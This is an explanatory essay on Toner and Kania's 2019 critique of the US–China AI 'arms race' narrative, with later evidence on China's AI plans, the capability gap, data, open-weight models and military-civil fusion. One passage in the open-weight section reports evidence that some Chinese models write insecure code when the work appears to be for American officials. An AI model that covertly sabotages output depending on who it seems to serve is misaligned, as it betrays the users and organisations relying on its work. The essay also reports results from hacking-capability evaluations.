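# Helen Toner and Elsa Kania's 2019 critique of the US–China AI arms-race narrative

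## The 2019 podcast and the fears it answered

On 30 August 2019 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI and other powerful technologies, released a podcast episode called *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*. In about 49 minutes, the host, Ariel Conn, interviewed Helen Toner and Elsa Kania, two analysts of Chinese technology. For about two years American officials, executives and journalists had spoken of an AI "arms race" with China, and Kania called that description wrong and misleading for a technology with so many civilian uses. Neither speaker denied that the two countries were competing. Kania thought China was already an AI "powerhouse", though not yet a superpower, and that the United States was in a fairly good position but might throw it away. Toner closed by advising listeners to worry less about how much data China had or about its government's plans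 working perfectly the first time. She wanted them to focus more on the Chinese Communist Party's willingness to use extremely oppressive measures, and on whether the United States could still attract and keep talented researchers.

An arms race is a build-up of weapons by rival states, each arming faster than it otherwise would in response to the other. "AI race" is a broader term for countries competing to reach some goal in AI first. That goal could be military, but it could also be economic growth or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. People who fear losing a race to AGI often assume that the winner would gain a decisive lead, one so large that the loser could never catch up. A contest is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

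A general-purpose technology is one that people use across the whole economy, like electricity. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) put AI in that class, closer to the combustion engine than to a weapon, but still predicted many AI arms races. Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore isn't enough alone to settle whether the arms-race narrative is right.

Toner was then director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had opened at Georgetown University that year. She had earlier advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at the Open Philanthropy Project, then lived in Beijing for nine months, studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of an Oxford research centre. She had already discussed the subject in April on Rationally Speaking's *Misconceptions about China and artificial intelligence* (2019), arguing that the arms-race idea was flawed and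 that common measures overstated China's abilities.

Kania was a research fellow at CSET and a doctoral student at Harvard, and also held a post at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. She studied innovation in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. She told Franz-Stefan Gady, in *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition* (2020), that she began her research because she thought the American national security community was consistently underestimating Chinese ambitions and advances. She came to worry about overestimation as well. On the podcast, she said Washington had swung from doubting that China could innovate at all to fearing that it was winning in AI, 5G and even quantum computing.

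### How the phrase caught on

"AI arms race" started out as a warning. CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) quotes a 2015 open letter in which AI and robotics researchers wrote that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". But by 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, was using the phrase to argue for more American spending on AI. He said that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was "not yet in it".

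American military thinking was part of what had changed in between. Toner pointed out that defence planners no longer saw terrorists as the main threat and had turned to "near-peer" rivals, chiefly China and Russia. This shift had taken some years. In *The New Arms Race in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article, Barnes and Chin (2018) described a Pentagon review four years earlier, when planners concluded that Chinese advances would erode America's ability to project force far from its shores and began looking for technologies to restore its advantage. According to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, competition between great powers became the organising principle of foreign policy under President Trump, and comparisons with the Cold War became almost daily. Officials who thought in those terms were bound to see Chinese success in AI as a military matter.

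The other ingredient was AlphaGo, a Google program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016, before an audience that Brookings puts at more than 280 million, most of them Chinese. Experts had not expected a machine to win at Go for another ten or fifteen years, Kania said, and Chinese officials and officers took the match as a measure of American ability. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) cites a publication from a command centre of China's Central Military Commission which argued that the victory showed AI's "enormous potential" in combat command. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's own top player, Ke Jie, and the authorities blocked live coverage. The fear of falling behind thus took hold in China before it did in Washington. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, wrote on the Asia Society's website that the victories became China's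 "Sputnik Moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Axios covered it that week under the headline *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). A few months later Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who chaired an advisory board for the Pentagon, summed up the plan for an audience in Washington: China would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025 and would dominate the AI industries by 2030 (CNAS, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017).

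Schmidt was paraphrasing what he took to be Beijing's timetable. He himself expected the American lead to last about five more years, with the two countries possibly level at the end, and found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), nevertheless presented the timetable as his own forecast. Schmidt also disliked the term "arms race", according to the article, in part because he thought it inaccurate to define AI as a weapon.

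Allen found that a Chinese government think tank also used the language of arms races. In September 2018, it urged China's leaders to avoid AI arms races between countries, while China was developing and exporting increasingly autonomous weapons. Allen did not take this as proof of bad faith, since states have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

### What was in the 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Kania and three others translated it into English for DigiChina as *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The plan sets goals in three steps, each with a target for the size of the AI industry and a larger target for related industries.

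| By | Goal | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels; China the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

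Schmidt therefore overstated the 2025 goal. The State Council hoped to lead in *some* technologies by then, a much weaker goal than surpassing the United States.

Much of the text concerns problems at home, such as an ageing population, pressure on the environment and an economy that needs new sources of growth. Kania read it as part of an effort to escape the "middle-income trap", the stall in growth that many countries experience after they rise out of poverty. In the shorter passages on the military, the State Council wanted AI to support command decisions and defence equipment. It also called for civilian and military researchers to share results under military-civil fusion, China's strategy of linking its defence sector with private companies and universities.

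China's State Council opened *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) with a notice asking provincial governments, ministries and other state bodies to implement it carefully. Kania observed that the plan first appeared only in Chinese and that, as far as she could tell, the government never translated it, whereas the Beijing AI Principles, a 2019 ethics code, came out in English. Phrases about seizing the "commanding heights", which alarmed foreign readers, are common in Chinese science plans.

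Her fellow translator Rogier Creemers went further. In his part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), an analysis published alongside the translation, he argued that the plan was not a moonshot because it lacked a single clear objective. He saw it as a long list of wishes with little on how to achieve them beyond spending money, and he thought some of its phrases were there to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. An American newspaper later compared the plan to the Apollo 11 mission.

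The plan's domestic audience doesn't make its ambition less real. If anything, instructions to the people who control budgets are better evidence of intent than a speech for foreigners. Creemers himself warned against treating the plan as a paper exercise, and Kania described a powerful response at every level of government. Allen estimated total state spending on AI at tens of billions of dollars, with at least two regional governments committing 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion) each.

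The State Council also claimed that China ranked second in the world for scientific papers and patents in AI and led in speech and image recognition. But it conceded that China still lagged behind the developed countries, and that it lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lacked high-end chips, and had far fewer top researchers than it needed. Developers need such chips for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

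### "A little bit farcical"

The phrase is Toner's, and she meant the way each government's planning documents set off the other's.

The sequence began in May 2016, when President Obama's White House announced a series of actions to start a public discussion of AI. In October it published two reports, including the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), written by a task force under the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC). A third paper followed in December. In *What to Learn from US Govt Strategy on AI*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2016) thought that the October reports got less press than they might have because Americans were busy with an election. Kania suspected that the research plan had, in some respects, more attentive readers in Beijing than in the United States. That is plausible, since Allen found that Chinese government organisations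 routinely translate and analyse American reports on AI.

China released its plan nine months after the October reports, and several people noticed the similarity. Foreign Policy ran an article titled *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In the New York Times article *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, Kania called the American documents "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. By the time of the podcast, she had softened this to one factor among several.

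The *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, which CSET has translated, dates from May 2016, five months before the American reports, and it carried out a State Council policy of 2015. China therefore did not get the idea of planning for AI from Washington. It is safer to say that the American reports, together with AlphaGo, may have helped turn an industrial programme into a national strategy.

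Americans who read the Chinese plan then asked where their own was. Schmidt told his audience that the United States had no national strategy and that this was its own Sputnik moment. About six months after the plan's release, the New York Times article quoted Jack Clark, then in charge of policy at OpenAI, as saying that the government might have plenty of small initiatives but had no central strategy. Michael Kratsios, who was running the White House science office, replied that AI had been a priority "since Day 1", while the administration was proposing to cut science and technology research by 15 percent. Allen, in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, warned that without new money and a strategic vision the United States might lose the race for supremacy in AI research.

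Kania also complained that the United States had no answer to China's AI strategy, even though she did so in an article against the arms-race idea, *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (Defense One, 2018). The United States had published its own research strategy in 2016, which helped to inspire the Chinese document, but it was forgotten after a new administration let it drop from view.

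President Trump responded on 11 February 2019 by signing the executive order that created the American AI Initiative. *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019) declared the United States already the world leader in AI and set out principles on research, technical standards, training, public trust and foreign markets. It named no rival country, referring only to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". It directed agencies to budget an "appropriate" amount for AI research without giving a figure. The American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), published the next day, listed the level of research spending among the big unanswered questions.

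Toner's impression was that the fuss over the lack of a strategy had since died down. If an order with no spending figure was enough to quiet the critics, much of their complaint had been about not having a document. Kania agreed that the debate had dwelt too much on what it would mean to have a strategy, but she did not dismiss the underlying worry. She thought Americans still sometimes took their leadership in new technologies for granted when it was much more contested than they supposed.

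When Conn asked whether the rhetoric was cooling, Toner said she had seen only a slight rebalancing over the previous six to twelve months. Around the time of the plan's release, some people had begun to say that China was perhaps already ahead in AI research, using arguments she considered poorly supported. Concern was still high in August 2019, but she thought it "not at all clear" that China had caught up in any meaningful way.

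## Why Toner and Kania rejected the term "arms race"

In January 2020, Kania told Gady that talk of an "AI arms race" had left her "absolutely exhausted". She had been arguing against the phrase since at least April 2018, when she wrote about it for Defense One, and her reasons had hardly changed. She held that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and is still immature, that its economic effects may outweigh its military ones, and that American and Chinese research is closely intertwined. Toner later added a separate and harder-to-answer argument about what makes something a race at all.

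### Kania's case

In the 2018 article, Kania described "artificial intelligence" as a catch-all for many techniques, which armed forces could use to defend networks, sort surveillance video, plan supplies or predict vehicle breakdowns. A race to build "killer robots" would cover only a small part of this. A country also can't count its rival's AI the way a navy counts battleships. Kania told Gady that outsiders can't verify how autonomous a drone is without understanding its technical workings, and she feared that states would misjudge the military balance as a result. The rivalry may therefore be no safer even if "arms race" is the wrong term.

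Her claim that the technology was immature was bound to become outdated. In 2018 she thought it too "nascent and brittle" for fully autonomous weapons to be imminent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) cited press reports that American forces had struck more than 2,000 targets in Iran in four days. Their main data system was Maven, which works alongside Anthropic's Claude model. Ferguson thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's importance, but armed forces that rely on AI to find targets in a war are well past the experimental stage.

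On the podcast, Kania said that AI's economic and social effects might matter more than its military ones in the near term, and noted that she was speaking as a military analyst. She also worried that arms-race talk distracted from long-term growth, which she considered the foundation of the rivalry. Paul Scharre gives a historical precedent in his 2021 Texas National Security Review article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's grew by 7 percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. On this reading, economic competition is no gentler than military competition, because it helps determine who can win later wars.

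The point about shared research is the weakest of the four objections to the term. Kania was right that American and Chinese researchers worked together extensively, and she wanted that to continue, though she objected to some of it, such as joint papers on target recognition. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other while they raced to build battleships before the First World War, so close ties don't rule out an arms race, even if they make one more damaging.

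### "What do you mean by who?"

Kania said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that people often asked her who was winning the AI race, and that she usually responded by questioning the terms. She asked whether "who" meant companies or countries, what would count as winning and how to measure it, and whether the goal was something like AGI or the best use of AI across an economy and a society.

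Which country leads can depend on the measure used. Kania suggested to Gady that the American military might come to lead in cyber operations and the Chinese in autonomous hypersonic weapons, while Russia might have more experience of using unmanned systems in cities. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* lists research spending, manufacturing capacity and business adoption among other possible measures. Analysts agree so little on which measures matter strategically that a careful selection can support almost any story.

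Whether selling American chips to China helps the United States win an AI race depends on how winning is defined. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 25 September 2025, Toner noted that David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", had defined winning against China as having a larger share of the chip market. By that measure, every sale to China helps the United States, but it does the opposite if winning means having computing power that China lacks.

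### Testing the term against a definition

Scharre borrowed his test from a 1979 article by Michael D. Wallace. For Wallace, an arms race occurs when two or more states simultaneously increase their military spending at abnormal rates because of their military rivalry, not for domestic reasons. Their foreign and defence policies must also depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25 percent.

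Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race concerning policy and capabilities, but that military AI did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition".

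Wallace's test requires a growth rate rather than a share of the budget, but the arithmetic still supports Scharre. Doubling AI spending in a single year would have increased the Pentagon's total budget by only 0.7 percent. Moving from normal growth to the lower edge of Wallace's range for an arms race would have taken another five percentage points of growth. That would have required an additional $35 billion for AI, seven times what the Pentagon was already spending on it.

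However, Scharre's figures cover only American spending, and an arms race needs at least two sides. The figures are also rough. Gady put the Pentagon's research spending on AI and machine learning at almost $1 billion for what appears to be the same year, a fifth of Bloomberg's estimate. Scharre acknowledged that AI spending is hard to calculate and that other scholars use different thresholds for an arms race or none, although most look for an unusually rapid build-up.

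A bigger difficulty is that companies pay for most AI development. Scharre replied that counting their money would weaken the case for an "arms" race, since most of it doesn't go into weapons. That was reasonable in 2021, but it is less convincing now that a commercial model can also be used as a cyberweapon. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. An attacker could use such flaws, yet the cost of building the model that found them would not appear in a defence budget.

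Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. If one military automates its decisions to react faster, its rival may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines decide badly, and both may end up with less control over a war than before. Scharre's objection to the phrase "arms race" was narrower than his title suggests, since he was willing to call this an arms race in speed, in the sense in which biologists speak of one between predators and prey.

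### Those who do see a race

In the CNAS piece that compared AI to the combustion engine, Michael Horowitz began by saying that an AI arms race was coming. He expected many separate races rather than one between the United States and China, as countries, and in some cases violent groups, developed algorithms or adapted commercial ones for particular tasks. Few of these races would meet Wallace's definition. Horowitz and Kania agreed on most of the facts, and their dispute was largely about how loosely to use the term "arms race".

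Ferguson disagrees more deeply. He sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. He compares the present to 1945–1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. He argues that China has reason to fear an American cyberattack while it lacks a model like Mythos. It may therefore act first, perhaps by asserting control over the waters around Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. This is a security dilemma, and it could arise without any jump in military spending. As a remedy, he proposes an arms-control agreement on AI.

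In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) argue that China would cheat on any agreement, and that the United States should deny China chips and move as quickly as possible. Yet they too reject the idea that AI is a class of weapons. In a section that they say Claude largely wrote, they call AI a general-purpose capability and conclude that inspectors could never verify limits on it, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

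Kania had made a similar point in 2018. By then 26 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but she doubted that a ban would work. She expected states to struggle to agree on what to prohibit and to verify compliance. The technology was also spreading through commercial products, and no major military seemed likely to limit itself. Her claim that AI is not a weapon, which she used to argue against alarmist language, is therefore also a reason to doubt the usual means of restraining an arms race.

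Kania and the two later writers disagree about what to do next. She wanted rival militaries to agree on testing standards and on fail-safes that would keep people in control of their systems. She cited the electronic locks that the United States developed to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and later shared openly. Such cooperation only requires each side to accept that both would suffer from an accident, even if neither trusts the other's intentions.

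### Does AI have a finish line?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Toner said she was "perfectly happy" to describe the United States and China as competing on AI. She objected to the word "race" because a race has a finish line, and whoever crosses it second gets nothing. She thought AI might instead keep improving and spread through many uses, in which case the competition would continue and a country that was slightly behind at one point would not have lost permanently.

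She knew that people who disagreed saw the first AI that can improve itself as the finish line. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Situational Awareness* argues that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run vast numbers of them at once, which might fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. Each generation would help to build a better one, so a lead of months could grow into an enormous gap in ability. If the leader turned that gap into military power before anyone caught up, it would have a decisive lead.

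The argument holds only if AI speeds up AI research and each gain brings the next one sooner. Even then, the leader pulls away only if the others can't use their own AI in the same way or copy the leader's results.

Toner also told Wiblin that the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its best models. If China can steal them, building a model first is less of an advantage than it seems. But she added that a thief might lack the compute to make full use of a stolen model, as China does in the *AI 2027* scenario. She thought it was still unclear what form the competition would take, and that it was risky to make decisions as if a winner-take-all race were certain.

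### How the assumption changes a decision

An example with invented numbers shows why she called it risky. Developer A is two months ahead of developer B, and what they are building will produce gains worth 100 over the next five years. If A releases on schedule, it has a 10 percent chance of a failure that wipes out its gains. Three more months of safety testing would cut the risk to 5 percent, but B would release a month before A.

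Suppose first that the winner takes everything. A has a 90 percent chance of getting 100 if it releases on schedule, for an expected gain of 90. If it delays, it comes second and gets nothing, so it would refuse to wait even if the testing removed all risk.

Suppose the two developers split the gains in proportion to how many months each has had its system on the market. If A releases on schedule, it has 60 months to B's 58, and its share is 50.8. If A delays, it has 57 months to B's 58, and its share is 49.6. Allowing for the risk of failure, waiting is now the better choice.

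| A's expected gain | Release on schedule | Delay three months |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 90 | 0 |
| Gains split by time on the market | 45.8 | 47.1 |

In the second case the delay would be worthwhile as long as testing brought the risk below about 7.7 percent. The technology and the danger are the same in both, and only A's belief about the prize has changed. (The example also leaves out harm to everyone else, which would make testing more valuable to society than it is to A.)

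The size of the lead matters too. If A were four months ahead, it could use three of them for testing and still finish first. Even under winner-take-all rules, it would then expect 95 from waiting and 90 from releasing on schedule. This is one argument for a long lead, such as the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic, as quoted by Ferguson, hopes the United States can "lock in", but it holds only if the leader is willing to use up some of that time.

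### Is China running the same race?

In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into manufacturing, science, public services and much else. At a panel recorded in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke said the document contains no mention of AGI.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the government's priorities for 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. He also noticed military metaphors and talk of "fierce international competition", similar to the language of the American AI Action Plan. AGI has only a small place in the plan. According to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), the draft committed China to "explore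 development paths" for AGI, alongside work on AI agents and other technologies. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritizes its wide use, which is close to Kania's view of AI.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two of Toner's colleagues at CSET, find that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI in several ways alongside the wide use of AI, and they warn against concluding that China has lost interest in AGI. Some Chinese researchers work on large language models like those of American companies. Others try to imitate the brain, connect computers to it, or build AI into machines that learn from the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists consider this last approach the most likely to produce an early form of AGI, so a programme to put AI into factories and streets could serve both aims.

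The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* goes further and calls AGI a top priority for the Communist Party. Its best evidence is institutional. In 2020, for instance, the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute devoted to general AI, and in 2023 the city adopted measures to promote the field. Its reading of national policy is less convincing, since it counts the AI Plus plan's calls for AI agents and foundation models as steps towards AGI.

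Part of the dispute is about translation. Toner told Wiblin that the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, a much more modest idea. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* raises the same doubt about the new plan. Hannas and Chang disagree, telling Mercy Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably. That is good evidence of how Chinese writers generally use the term, but it isn't conclusive about what officials meant by one cautious line in a five-year plan.

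A government can also want AGI without believing that whoever gets there first wins everything. In 2025, Toner saw no evidence that China's leaders were pursuing AGI the way the leading American companies and China's DeepSeek were. She didn't think the American government was fully convinced of its importance either. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* similarly finds Chinese policymakers more focused on making models efficient and getting people to use them.

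China's present priorities may not be entirely by choice. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer argued that American limits on chip sales were pushing China to get more out of the hardware it had. It is hard to know what Beijing would do with as many chips as it wanted. And if Aschenbrenner is right about self-improving AI, China's present priorities offer only limited reassurance, because a company like DeepSeek could pursue that goal without waiting for the government to adopt it.

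## What they said about China, checked against later evidence

Much of what Toner said about China on the podcast goes back to *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 book review she wrote with Zwetsloot and Ding. The review disputed Kai-Fu Lee's prediction in *AI Superpowers* that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI. Lee thought researchers had already made the big discovery, deep learning, and that the advantage would now pass to countries with plenty of data, ambitious entrepreneurs and a helpful government. The reviewers admired his account of Chinese business, but thought that basic research still mattered a great deal and that he had exaggerated the value of China's data and state projects.

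### How far behind China is

Toner said in 2019 that it was not at all clear China had caught up. Judging by the models companies have released, it still hasn't, though it has come much closer. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), Jeffrey Ding estimated that Chinese labs had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding wrote that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind. They got this estimate from Chinese researchers and used it to argue that the United States could regulate AI without fear of being overtaken.

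By September 2025 Toner considered that figure "clearly not right anymore", and she told Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview that the gap was more like six to twelve months. The smallest gap she had seen was three months, between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and DeepSeek's R1. She cited Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, who had argued that catching up was easiest at that point because reasoning models were new and still needed little compute. OpenAI then scaled up the method, and nine months after it previewed o3 she knew of no Chinese equivalent. Reuters' *China nearly on par with US in AI, Trump official warns* (2025) reported that David Sacks had given a lower estimate of three to six months that June.

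The newer estimates rest mostly on tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs Chinese models on its own servers and finds the American model that each one most resembles. It published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) covers an earlier test. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* (2026) reports results from British government researchers who compared the models' hacking skills. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gave his overall judgement to Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

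| Period or model | Chinese lag | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Best models on a combined index | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4, tested April 2026 | About 8 months | All the skills tested | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | About 6 months | All the skills tested | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | About 4 months | Hacking | CAISI |
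| A Chinese model released June 2026 | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 a year earlier) | Hacking | The Washington Post |
| Summer 2026 | 6 to 8 months | Expert judgement | Froman |

Other figures make the two countries look almost level. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 percent. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6 percent, and the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October.

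These percentages compare performance scores, which bunch together when a test is easy. On one set of competition maths problems, CAISI recorded 98.6 percent for GLM-5.2 and 99.5 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a task that involved rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent. A model can therefore score within a few percent of another and still be six months behind it.

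CAISI's scale avoids this problem by accounting for how hard each task is. A rise of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that used to succeed half the time would then succeed 91 percent of the time, while one that started at 91 percent would rise only to 99, although both improved in ability by the same amount.

Developers' own claims need similar care. Moonshot AI said that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was comparable to the best American models. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills for *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on a target,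 while the leading models succeeded in 20 on average. Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 465* that the British institute also found open-weight models further behind in other tests than on narrow hacking tasks. He suspected that they generalise less well than their scores suggest.

If progress speeds up, the gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. American companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so comparisons of public models probably understate their lead. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag might grow to as much as nine months.

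### Was China's data an advantage?

Lee had called China the "Saudi Arabia of data", and many Americans worried that a country with so many internet users and such weak privacy rules would build better AI. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Toner gave reasons to doubt this. She said that companies can't always use the data they own. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, kept much of its data locked inside separate departments, and data scientists joke that they spend 90 percent of their time cleaning data before they can solve anything. She also said that American companies often have as many users as their Chinese rivals because they draw them from all over the world.

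She considered two other reasons more important. First, data mainly helps with the problem it comes from, so records of purchases on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, can be used to predict more purchases there but not to train a computer to read aerial photographs. Second, some systems generate their own data. The first AlphaGo learned from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger by playing only against itself. Kania added that the PLA would gain little from civilian phone data and would have to organise its own data, or generate more through simulations and war games.

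Reasoning models support much of this. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote many attempts at each problem, a program marked the final answers, and training made the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. DeepSeek didn't need human-written solutions or the shopping records of a billion people for this stage.

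The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is limited because AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules of Go, while R1-Zero began as a language model already trained on an enormous quantity of human text. Language models also weaken Toner's claim that data helps only with closely related tasks, since training on general text improves performance at translation, programming and much else. Her example still holds, because the useful text was mostly on the open internet, where American companies could collect it too.

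Chinese developers have since come to want data from American companies. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. McGuire told Froman that this lets a company skip much, but not all, of the most expensive work, and that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted this way. If that is right, data did matter to the competition, but the valuable data came from American models.

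### WeChat and open-weight models

Toner concluded that Western countries could stay competitive while keeping strict privacy laws or tightening them. She thought privacy might even help their companies abroad. In her view, WeChat had struggled to spread beyond China and the Chinese diaspora because people knew that its messages reached the Chinese government.

TikTok was already a problem for this argument in 2019, because it had a Chinese owner and a huge foreign audience. Competition from WhatsApp and other apps that people's friends already used may explain WeChat's failure abroad just as well as distrust does.

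Chinese open-weight models have since spread much further than WeChat did. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, businesses across the American economy already use them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) reports that on platforms such as OpenRouter they cost as little as a seventeenth as much as comparable American models.

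But a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers sends no messages to China. Toner's explanation for WeChat may therefore be correct without applying much to open-weight models, which can spread without the trust that a messaging app needs. Distrust now centres on how the models behave. McGuire cited evidence that Chinese models are more likely to write insecure code when the work appears to be for American officials, and warned that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether later training has removed the tendency. Privacy may also matter again as the models grow. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so most customers have to use a cloud service, and if they choose a Chinese one, it will handle their data.

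### Military-civil fusion

Four weeks before the podcast, the investor Peter Thiel published a New York Times article, *Good for Google, Bad for America*, attacking Google for doing AI research in China. Google had declined to continue with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse aerial images for the Pentagon. Toner often heard people in Washington conclude from these two facts that Google would help China's military but not America's. They assumed that China's military immediately gets whatever anyone discovers in China.

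Toner and Kania both thought Thiel's argument was badly oversimplified. Thiel had linked to an article on military-civil fusion by their colleague Lorand Laskai, who said Thiel had clearly not read it. Google still worked on other American defence projects, and Amazon and Microsoft were competing for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Kania called military-civil fusion "quite aspirational". She saw new industrial parks, joint laboratories and a lot of investment, but few measurable results. She also found it ironic that Americans treated the policy as exotic, since China was partly copying the way the Pentagon worked with universities and companies.

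She did see a danger in it. Google's employees could protest against Maven, but she doubted that Chinese workers could organise in the same way or that a Chinese company would refuse its government outright. She wanted limits on joint research with institutions such as the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, but opposed a general ban on American AI work in China.

In 2025 CSET published an analysis of almost 3,000 PLA contract notices for AI. Toner said in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that her colleagues had used language models to sort them. They found giant state-owned arms makers among the suppliers, but also universities without traditional links to defence and small, newer companies. By then military-civil fusion had at least partly become ordinary purchasing, so Kania's description of it as "aspirational" no longer fit well. But the contracts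 don't support Thiel's view that the PLA automatically receives all Chinese research, because it would then have no need to buy it.

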